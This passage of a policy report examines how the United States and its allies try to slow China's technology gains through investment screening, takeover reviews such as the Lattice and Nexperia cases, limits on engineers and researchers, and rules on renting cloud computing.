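An American investor on a Chinese company's board learns what the company can do and where it is struggling. Critics worry that the United States will lose this knowledge of Chinese industry. Requiring notification partly addresses the concern, because the government learns about deals without stopping them, and the proposal would extend this requirement to more chip companies. For AI and most of the biotechnology it covers, however, the proposal would ban deals rather than require notice of them. Treasury would learn less about Chinese robotics by forbidding investments like Amidi's than by receiving prompt notice of them. Defenders of the proposal can answer that what investors learn rarely reaches officials anyway, and that a start-up gains more from the relationship than Washington does.

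Investors from other countries can also replace American ones. Rhodium reports that Treasury is especially concerned about biotechnology, where large American drug companies would lose access to Chinese innovation while European ones kept it. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules. The value of the American programme will depend partly on whether Europe does so. If foreign investors offer the same contacts and advice, the ban deprives American firms of returns without denying China much. But European funds are unlikely to replace American investors fully, because they would find it harder to provide American customers and the reputation of an American backer.

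### How screening fares as an industry matures

An industry that still depends on imports has few companies for investors to back, so a ban stops few deals. Each deal may matter more, though, because the founders have nobody at home to learn from. By the time the industry is substituting for imports, many companies have a working product but still need managers, customers and cost discipline, which a good investor provides. Screening probably hurts the industry most at this stage, but export controls work against screening by sending customers to domestic suppliers.

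Screening is less useful against China's AI developers. DeepSeek built R1 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and more investment would not have persuaded Beijing to let in the Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong. The proposal's strictest new rule applies to a field where China already competes with the United States and needs chips more than investors. The rule makes more sense for robotics start-ups such as Noematrix, which are younger and need to find industrial customers.

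Some biotechnology already flows from China to the United States, as American drug companies look to China for new medicines. Investing there can give them early access to a discovery, and a ban on such investment would leave more of those discoveries to their European competitors.

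## Can reviewing foreign takeovers keep technology at home?

Boban (2025) explains in *Outbound Investment Screening in the EU* that a country that lags in a technology can import it, buy a foreign company that has it, or invite foreign companies in and make them share it. Someone who buys the company also gets things that imports rarely include, such as unpublished designs and the engineers who know why earlier versions failed. Governments screen inbound investment to stop rivals from acquiring technology this way.

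A foreign buyer can gain access to a company's technology without buying the whole company. An investor with 8% of the shares and a seat on the board can see product plans and test results. A joint venture or a licence can transfer technology without changing who owns the company. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD licensed its server processor technology to joint ventures with a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties. Within about two years the partner was producing its own version.

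### How an American review works

The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine departments and White House offices. Most filings are voluntary, but companies file because the government does not normally reopen a deal that CFIUS has cleared. The committee has 45 days for a first review and can add 45 more for an investigation. If it finds a risk that no condition would remove, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Companies can instead file a short declaration. CFIUS must respond to it within 30 days, but may do so by asking for a full notice.

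CFIUS divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the buyer's intention and ability to do harm, vulnerability is whatever exposes the American company to that harm, and consequence is the resulting damage to national security. If a Chinese state fund buys a chain of bakeries, there may be a threat but there is hardly any vulnerability. If it buys the only American maker of a radar chip, all three are high. A Canadian pension fund buying the same chipmaker would pose much less of a threat, and CFIUS might approve the deal with conditions.

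Such conditions can forbid the transfer of certain designs, require a factory to stay in the United States or restrict the investor's contact with the company's staff. Some companies must appoint a government-approved director or security officer. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and its members made 40 site visits that year. Inspectors can check who has access to a server more easily than they can check what an engineer tells a shareholder in private.

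Until 2018 CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreigner control. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act let it also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, provided the investor gets an active role. The act also made some filings compulsory. The investor with 8% and a board seat would now have to file if the company made critical technology that the investor would need an export licence to obtain. Early drafts of the act also covered technology that American companies put into foreign joint ventures. After companies objected, Congress left such deals to export controls, so CFIUS still would not review a licence like AMD's.

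Because compulsory filing is linked to export licences, it may not cover a technology too new to be on a control list. Kilcrease (2023), in *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, therefore proposed a separate list of emerging technologies.

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 in 2024 but below an earlier peak of 440, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 207 were full notices, and CFIUS investigated 114 of them. It attached conditions to 25. Companies withdrew 61 notices but refiled 51, usually to gain time to negotiate. They abandoned seven deals over security concerns and three for commercial reasons, and presidential orders prohibited two. These figures leave out buyers who never made an offer because they expected a refusal.

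Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but refilings inflate that number. Chinese investors made only eight of the year's filings about critical technology companies, compared with 20 by Japanese investors.

### European and British rules

In April 2019, 14 members of the European Union had no screening of foreign investments, according to JD Supra's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. A buyer could set up or acquire a company in one of them and use it to invest elsewhere in the single market. The European Union's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026) requires every member to screen foreign investments, including those made through a foreign investor's European subsidiary. Investors will need advance approval for deals in listed chip, quantum and AI technologies, among other fields, because a government cannot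 take back access to technology once a buyer has it. The rules apply from 17 January 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*.

Unlike both systems, Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, also covers purchases of assets, including know-how. The government first blocked a deal under the act in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a Beijing company.

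| | United States | European Union, from 2028 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | CFIUS or the president | Each member state | A government minister |
| Compulsory filing | Some deals involving critical technology or foreign governments | Deals in listed fields that give the investor influence | Stakes above 25% in 17 sensitive fields |
| First review | 45 days | 45 days | 30 working days |
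| Completed deals | Open to review unless CFIUS has cleared them | Open for at least 15 months, or 24 if the investor failed to file in advance as required | Usually open for five years |
| Technology licences alone | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

European governments also block few deals. In the year to March 2025, the British government received 1,143 notifications, examined 56 deals in depth and issued 17 final orders, most of which imposed conditions. According to the European Commission, EU members blocked about 1% of the deals they formally screened in 2024.

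### Lattice, blocked before the sale

Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company, makes programmable chips, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after buying them. In November 2016 it agreed to sell itself for $1.3 billion to Canyon Bridge, a new investment firm backed by Chinese state money. The companies filed with CFIUS three times and offered conditions, but could not satisfy the committee. Most buyers give up at that point, but Canyon Bridge and Lattice took their case to President Trump, who blocked the sale in September 2017. The Treasury Department cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role, the security of the chip supply chain and the American government's use of Lattice products.

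Lattice stayed independent and prospered, and by the end of 2021 its market value was about $10 billion. But within two weeks of losing the Lattice deal, Canyon Bridge agreed to pay £550 million for another chip designer, Imagination Technologies, a British company whose graphics processors Apple had used in the iPhone. Imagination avoided a CFIUS review by selling its American subsidiary separately. Britain did not yet have its screening act and let the sale go through.

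In 2020 Canyon Bridge's state-owned backer tried to put its directors on Imagination's board, but dropped the plan after British politicians objected. That year Imagination announced that Innosilicon, a Chinese chip designer, had licensed its newest graphics technology. The American veto had protected Lattice's technology, but the same buyer still acquired Imagination, whose products were closer to AI chips.

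### Nexperia, seized after the sale

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in huge numbers. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese electronics group Wingtech took control in 2019. The Netherlands had no general law for screening takeovers until 2023.

Nexperia's trouble began with American export controls. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Wingtech's owner Zhang Xuezheng, stayed, according to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). In late September the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The Dutch government intervened one day after it became clear that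 Nexperia would be among them, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*.

On 30 September the economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had used since 1952, and gained the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Zhang of improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. In a separate case brought by Nexperia board members, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

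China blocked exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October, according to Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*. Nexperia made wafers in Europe but sent most of them to China for packaging and testing. One plant in Dongguan had handled about 70% of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The ban left carmakers around the world scrambling for supplies. Beijing lifted it after Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in place.

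The company has since split in practice. Its Chinese units lost their supply of European wafers and found their own sources. Their top executive said in August 2026 that they had reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff, according to a report in Chinese state media, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others over this competing supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

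On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors. Wingtech says fines could reach €300 million and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A Dongguan court has frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia's interim chief executive still thinks the company could reunite with its Chinese operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

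Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for 2025, mostly because it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Revenue fell only 1%, to $2.04 billion, but that figure includes the Chinese units for the first nine months of the year. Nexperia is now adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

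The Dutch government said it wanted to keep Nexperia's production and knowledge available to Europe in an emergency. The European plants stayed outside Wingtech's control, but the dispute caused the kind of shortage in Europe that the minister had wanted to prevent. It also gave China a separate producer with a strong reason to stop buying European wafers. Washington suspended the ownership rule that November, but the court-appointed officials still say export controls would endanger the company if Wingtech regained control.

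A review in 2017 would have been less disruptive. The Dutch government could have refused the sale or required the owners to keep enough packaging capacity outside China. In 2022, Britain ordered Nexperia to sell a factory in Wales that it had bought the year before, and an American company took over the site. This was easier because the factory did not depend on a Chinese plant whose exports Beijing could block.

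### Where Chinese investment went

New Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from $27 billion in 2016 to $294 million in 2021, the last year in Kilcrease's data. She judges that screening has largely shut Chinese companies out of American chip and aerospace firms. In 2021, investment from the rest of the world recovered from the pandemic while Chinese investment kept falling, which supports her view.

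The 2018 reform can't explain the whole decline, because investment had already dropped to $15 billion in 2017. CFIUS was becoming stricter by then, and Beijing had also begun to restrict acquisitions abroad in late 2016 to stop money from leaving the country. Chinese venture investors stayed active for longer, joining 249 funding rounds for American start-ups in 2018 and investing about $3.2 billion.

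Chinese companies did not replace acquisitions in the United States with new plants there. Their spending on new US facilities peaked at $1 billion in 2015 and had fallen to $36 million by 2019. In Europe, by contrast, new plants overtook acquisitions in 2022 and made up more than three-quarters of Chinese investment in 2023, according to Rhodium Group and the German research institute MERICS. Stricter screening may have contributed to this shift, but most of the money went into electric cars and batteries, industries where Chinese companies had their own technology and wanted to be near customers. Investment statistics don't show how many would-be buyers licensed technology or hired a target's engineers instead.

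### What screening costs

Screening deprives some owners of their best offer. Canyon Bridge had offered Lattice's shareholders 30% more than the market price, although those who kept their shares eventually did far better. A start-up running out of money can't wait years for a better price. It may also lose an investor if the review is delayed. In 2025, lapses in government funding suspended the deadlines for CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total.

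Allied investors make most of the filings. In 2025 buyers from Japan, France, Israel and Germany made 64 filings about American critical technology companies, eight times as many as Chinese buyers. CFIUS exempts qualified investors from a few close allies from some reviews, and is testing a faster process for investors it already knows. Politics can still make the outcome unpredictable, even when the buyer is from an allied country that already has the technology, as with Japan and steelmaking. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it with conditions five months later.

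### What screening can still protect

A dependent industry may get less from a takeover than it paid for, because it lacks the engineers and suppliers to use what it bought. Acquisitions are probably most useful to a substituting industry, which can often make most of a product but is stuck on a few steps. For Chinese AI chips, those steps include stacking memory and bonding layers of logic. Small foreign companies often have the skills needed, and buying one could save years of trial and error. Screening takeovers also has an advantage over export controls. The company can still sell its products to China, so Chinese customers have no new reason to switch to domestic suppliers.

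Once the foreign industry supplies itself, screening has less technology to protect. China already makes older chips in bulk and did not need Nexperia to learn how to make transistors. A government may still want to keep a factory available in wartime or prevent a rival from buying up the remaining competitors, and conditions on supply suit these aims better than limits on sharing designs. Kilcrease notes that CFIUS increasingly has to weigh market share as well as technology transfer, and finds market share harder to assess.

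Sometimes the host country wants the rival's technology. Ford, for example, licensed battery technology from China's CATL for a plant in Michigan that Ford owns. Blocking such a deal would protect little, since the know-how is coming in. A reviewer would do better to check who controls the software and data, and whether local engineers will learn enough to run the plant if the partner leaves. The new European rules let member states decide whether to screen new plants, so a government that wants a Chinese battery factory can let one in without a review. The Chinese government may be less willing to let the technology leave, since it ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

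## Can limits on people keep know-how from spreading?

A company that can't buy a foreign chipmaker may still be able to hire its engineers. Much of their value is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that manuals don't convey. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded using published papers alone, and that all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

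Chipmaking depends heavily on such skill. When a factory's yield falls, an experienced engineer may recognise from the pattern of faulty chips on a wafer which machine needs cleaning. A newcomer with the same manual might need weeks of experiments to find the cause, while the factory keeps losing wafers. The quickest way to acquire this skill is to hire people who have it or to send others to learn beside them, and governments can limit both.

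### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

Only the Dutch company ASML has mastered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and it says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Yet a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The report relies largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, who said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's veterans.

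Recruiters looked for recently retired engineers of Chinese birth, who knew the technology well and faced fewer professional constraints. China's drive to recruit chip experts working abroad began in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Some recruits in Shenzhen worked under false names. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, joined a state institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

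The Shenzhen project also trains beginners. About 100 recent graduates take apart components of lithography machines and put them back together while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. The recordings presumably help preserve skills that would otherwise be lost when someone leaves.

By December 2025 the prototype had generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Its optics were a particular weakness. The mirrors in ASML's machines take months to make, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes them, so engineers hired from ASML may never have learned how. The team also needed parts, which it salvaged from older ASML machines and bought second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries. In June 2026 ASML denied that a complete EUV machine had reached China, according to Reuters' *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

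The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that outside experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. That could explain why a Shanghai start-up recently unveiled a light source that falls far short of commercial requirements. It fits the Shenzhen machine less well, because China kept that project secret. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chips, but it did not know at the start that the technology would work.

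Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher who called the case a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. It is less clear what the authorities could have done. ASML cannot restrict where its former employees work, European privacy law limits how far it can track them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support.

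Courts can do more when someone copies files and stays within their reach. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a former ASML employee to three years in prison for passing chipmaking files to Russia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). The defendant had also broken sanctions on Russia, and the European Union has no comparably broad sanctions on China.

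### American limits on sharing knowledge and on work

The US rule on deemed exports limits what controlled technology foreign staff may see at work without a licence. It does not apply to permanent residents, published information or most university research whose results are open to everyone. The rule works better for designs and process settings than for skills learned through experience, because a licence can specify which files an engineer may open but not what the engineer learns from watching colleagues repair a machine.

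Under the October 2022 rule on US persons, Americans who help an advanced Chinese chip factory without a licence can break the law even if they reveal no controlled information. The rule affected American executives and engineers at Chinese companies, as well as the field staff American toolmakers had sent to install and repair equipment. Chinese factories therefore lost help with machines they already owned, which a ban on new sales would not have caused.

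But people can change their nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. The rule also doesn't apply to foreigners outside the United States, so a retired ASML engineer with a Dutch or Chinese passport could take a job in Shenzhen without breaking it. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted Americans who work for companies from close allied countries, which leaves those governments to decide what these employees may do in China. The rule's own effect is hard to measure because Washington introduced it together with controls on equipment.

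### Poaching laws in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have to worry more about factory staff, since their companies make most of the world's advanced processors and memory. Taiwan's National Security Act, amended in 2022, sets prison terms of five to 12 years for passing core technologies to China. People who work on such technologies with government funding also need permission to travel there. Other Taiwanese rules punish Chinese companies that hire through disguised subsidiaries. In March 2025 investigators accused SMIC of using a Samoan company as a front to recruit engineers in Taiwan.

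South Korea's industrial technology law sets a minimum sentence of three years for taking a "national core technology" abroad. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing technology to the Chinese memory maker CXMT. That December, prosecutors said another Samsung engineer had copied hundreds of production steps by hand before moving to CXMT. Software that monitors a company's computers would not detect handwritten notes, let alone what an engineer remembers.

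Companies can also use contracts to delay an engineer's move to a competitor. Taiwanese law lets an employer bar a former employee from joining a competitor for up to two years, if the employer pays compensation. Two years is about one generation of AI chips, so some of the engineer's knowledge will be out of date by then. But a Chinese factory several generations behind could still use most of it.

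Vetting staff before they see sensitive technology may be more practical than pursuing them afterwards, but it has legal limits too. Dutch anti-discrimination law forbids screening only Chinese nationals, and the standard Dutch background certificate does not cover an applicant's conduct and connections outside the European Union. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a research institute, therefore proposes that companies identify their most valuable technology and examine everyone with direct access to it, according to *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference* (Tom's Hardware). Reviewers would consider how easily someone could be bribed or blackmailed, and junior staff and contractors would get lighter checks.

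### Visas and the China Initiative

Since June 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Officials have to judge applicants largely by where they have studied or worked. They may turn away a student whose research has no military use, and they can't predict whom a Chinese recruiter will approach ten years later.

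Research security rules apply to scientists who are already in the country. They generally require applicants for federal grants to disclose foreign jobs and funding. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics who had failed to make such disclosures. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen. One of those prosecuted was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The university closed his laboratory and his research group dispersed, but prosecutors dropped all charges a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative in early 2022.

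The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, began its own investigations in 2018. By July 2021 these had involved at least 214 scientists, 90% of them over links with China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied how the investigations affected American life scientists. It compared 35,140 who had published with co-authors in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries.

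*Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to compare Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans, but never with Europeans, with those who had done the reverse. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) looked at both China and the United States, starting with the rise in political tension in 2016.

| Study | Affected researchers | Comparison group | Number of papers | Citations |
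|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | In China, with American co-authors | In China, with European co-authors | Small fall | −6% |
| Flynn and colleagues | In China, relying on American papers | In China, relying on British papers | No significant change | Not measured |
| Jia and colleagues | American life scientists with co-authors in China | American life scientists with other foreign co-authors | −2.1% | −10.1% |
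| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese, in the United States | Other scientists in the United States | −2% to −6% | Not measured |

The two results for researchers in China differ partly because they concern different ties to American research. Anyone can read a published American paper, but a co-author can also help design an experiment and show partners how to make it work. Chinese researchers who lost co-authors may therefore have lost tacit knowledge that they could not get from reading. The World Bank's finding that Entity Listing reduced patents only at companies with American collaborators is consistent with this. The studies also measure different outcomes. Flynn and colleagues counted papers, while Aghion and colleagues found that most of the damage was to their quality. The number of papers in the top 5% of journals fell by around 9%, and the effect was strongest for the most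 productive researchers in fields that Americans dominated.

The harm per affected researcher was similar in the two countries. China probably lost more in total, since about 146,000 of its researchers worked with Americans in 2018, while 99,000 Americans worked with Chinese colleagues. Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that China published 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 72,000, but that it lost only 4% of its output across all journals. The upward trend in Chinese science continued.

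The pandemic also disrupted work between the two countries, although Jia and colleagues found that the American decline began in 2019. Several of the 12 scientists they interviewed said they had become less willing to start projects with colleagues in China. Since projects take years to reach publication, the losses in both countries may have grown after 2021, when the data end.

### Who stays and who leaves

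Most Chinese scientists who train in the United States remain there. Of those who earned science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas in 2017–2019, 83% still lived in the country in 2023, according to *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) from NCSES, a federal statistics agency. Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the US* (2022) reports an earlier count, in which 90% of Chinese graduates from 2000 to 2015 were still there in early 2017. The two figures cover different lengths of time since graduation, so they don't show how much the rate has fallen.

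The share of new Chinese doctoral graduates who planned to stay in the United States fell modestly, from 82.7% in 2012–2015 to 78.7% in 2020–2023, according to NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026). But the share with a definite U.S. job or research post rose from 49.4% to 60.1%. The number who planned to stay also grew, from about 14,900 to 18,400, because there were more graduates.

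Chinese AI researchers working in the United States have also tended to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers who had come from China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and published at a leading AI conference that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. The sample includes only people who had already established themselves in the United States, so it can't show how many younger researchers never came.

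Flynn and colleagues compared ethnically Chinese students with other students and found that between 2016 and 2019 the Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. Those who did enter became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. In both cases more of them went to other English-speaking countries, so China did not gain everyone the United States lost.

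Established scientists are also leaving in greater numbers. *Coming Home*, from the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, puts departures at about 900 in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share who moved to China rose from 48% to 67%, so the number moving there roughly quadrupled. American policy can explain only part of this. Using data from more than 2.3 million papers, Xie and colleagues found that returns to China had been rising steadily for years before the China Initiative and accelerated in most fields after it began. China was offering more money, prestige and capable assistants.

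Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin academics at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though many more people consider leaving than leave. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Academics with strong complaints may have been more likely to respond, and the researchers warn that their figures probably overstate the initiative's effect.

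The official figures end in 2023, before the latest American restrictions. ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) says that high fees for H-1B visas, the American work visas for foreign specialists, now deter employers from hiring foreign graduates. China has introduced a K visa for young scientists and engineers, which could attract graduates from India and South Korea as well as bring Chinese graduates home.

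### Exclude or recruit

The security argument is that averages are misleading when a few people can save a rival years of work. Most former ASML engineers never went to Shenzhen, but that does not matter if those who did knew how to build the machine. A confidentiality agreement cannot undo what they have already taught their new colleagues. Screening for disloyalty may not help either, because someone with no wish to spy can come under pressure. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes the Chinese government putting heavy pressure on Chinese staff in the Netherlands, and on their families, to hand over secrets. On this view, it is safer to limit who learns the most sensitive techniques, even if that excludes many harmless people.

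Supporters of openness reply that a researcher who stays in the United States strengthens American science and is unavailable to China. They argue that excluding researchers gives up this advantage to stop the minority who leave. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied the careers of science and engineering graduates since 1980, found that even those who leave continue to benefit the United States. American organisations made about 70% of the patent citations to papers these scientists wrote before they left and about 50% of those to their later papers. Organisations in the scientists' new countries made only about 10% of the citations to the later papers.

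Replacing foreign students with Americans would take extra investment in training. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, sees little evidence of enough investment, and so expects the United States to lose research capacity. Supporters of openness still want some safeguards. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* proposes "smart openness", which would keep most scientific contact while guarding against specific risks.

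Whether excluding Chinese students helps the United States depends partly on how many would have stayed. Suppose American universities turned away 100 Chinese doctoral students who would have behaved like the graduates of 2017–2019. They would deny training to about 17 who would have left within a few years and lose about 83 who would have stayed. If only these effects mattered, exclusion would be worthwhile only if each student who left would have helped China about five times as much as each who stayed would have helped the United States. If half the students would have left, the two contributions would only need to be equal. This calculation favors exclusion because it assumes that every student who leaves goes to China and ignores what the other 83 might do for Chinese employers if they never went abroad.

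A ratio of five to one seems implausible for most academic fields but could be far too low for EUV lithography. Very few people know how to build a reliable EUV light source, and no university course could quickly replace them. The studies of scientists also provide little evidence about such people. Shvadron and colleagues followed graduates with at least five publications, which leaves out many engineers whose employers keep their work secret. A government could reasonably apply strict limits to a small number of industrial specialists and still compete for the thousands of doctoral students.

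### When the rival trains its own experts

Excluding students hurts a rival most when it has few good laboratories and few people to run them. China passed that stage in AI some time ago, and a student whom an American university rejects can learn to train a frontier model in Beijing. Chinese institutions' share of the researchers at the conference that Sheehan and Zhuang studied rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Agarwal reports in *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing* that China now performs more research and development than any other country.

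A strong domestic system also makes each returning expert more useful. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) describes a study that compared 339 young scientists who accepted offers from a Chinese recruitment programme with 73 who declined. Those who went to China became more productive, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. In 1990, a returning engineer might have lacked both the equipment and the assistants needed to apply their knowledge.

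As China trains more experts, recruiting them becomes more valuable to the United States. They may know techniques that American companies lack, in batteries for example, and they take that know-how with them when they leave. But they are harder to attract when Chinese employers can offer frontier research and high pay, and Beijing already limits foreign travel by some AI staff. Restrictive American visa rules also help China keep its experts.

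Lithography remains an exception. In March 2025 the Chinese optics institute that helped get the Shenzhen prototype working advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, which suggests that China still has too few of them. The most useful recruits would now be people who can make and polish EUV mirrors, so checks on staff with access to that work would slow the project more than turning away more computer science students.

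## Can access to computing and AI models be controlled without controlling chips?

A Chinese AI company that can't import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in a data centre abroad. It sends its data and programs over a network and receives the finished model the same way, so no hardware enters China. In 2009 the Commerce Department concluded that providing computing like this was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After October 2022, Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent the processors that Nvidia could not sell them.

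For a government, the main advantage of chips being rented rather than sold is that the provider can cut off access. If a Chinese company buys 10,000 chips in January and Washington bans further sales in June, the company can keep using its chips for years. If it had rented them, it would lose access when the provider ended the service, although it would keep any model it had finished training. The provider also knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which a chipmaker can rarely find out after a sale.

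Renting chips is worse for the customer than owning them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* points out that tenants may have to share capacity and wait for the operator to install new chips.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers don't publish how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that don't offer cloud services, and chips used by the leading American AI developers. The remaining 9 million or so were available to customers from any country, so Chinese companies must have rented fewer than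 that.

The lower figure comes from deals that journalists have uncovered, and King thinks the true total is probably close to it. That is about three-quarters of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million H100 equivalents for all the computing available to Chinese companies, including what they rent from Western clouds. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated that Chinese AI companies need 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the second analyst already knew the first figure and admits to a lot of guesswork.

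Some deals are large. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through Nscale, a British cloud company. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Nscale's filings for an American share listing did not mention ByteDance directly. A supporting document named only the Singapore subsidiary that signed the contract.

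Southeast Asia is the main centre of this business. According to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times found that at least 29 of the region's 85 large data centres had Chinese customers or came from companies with some Chinese ownership. American banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in the companies involved.

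### The rule of November 2026

Washington acted during a scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese AI companies expected a crackdown and tried to reserve capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

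The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed.

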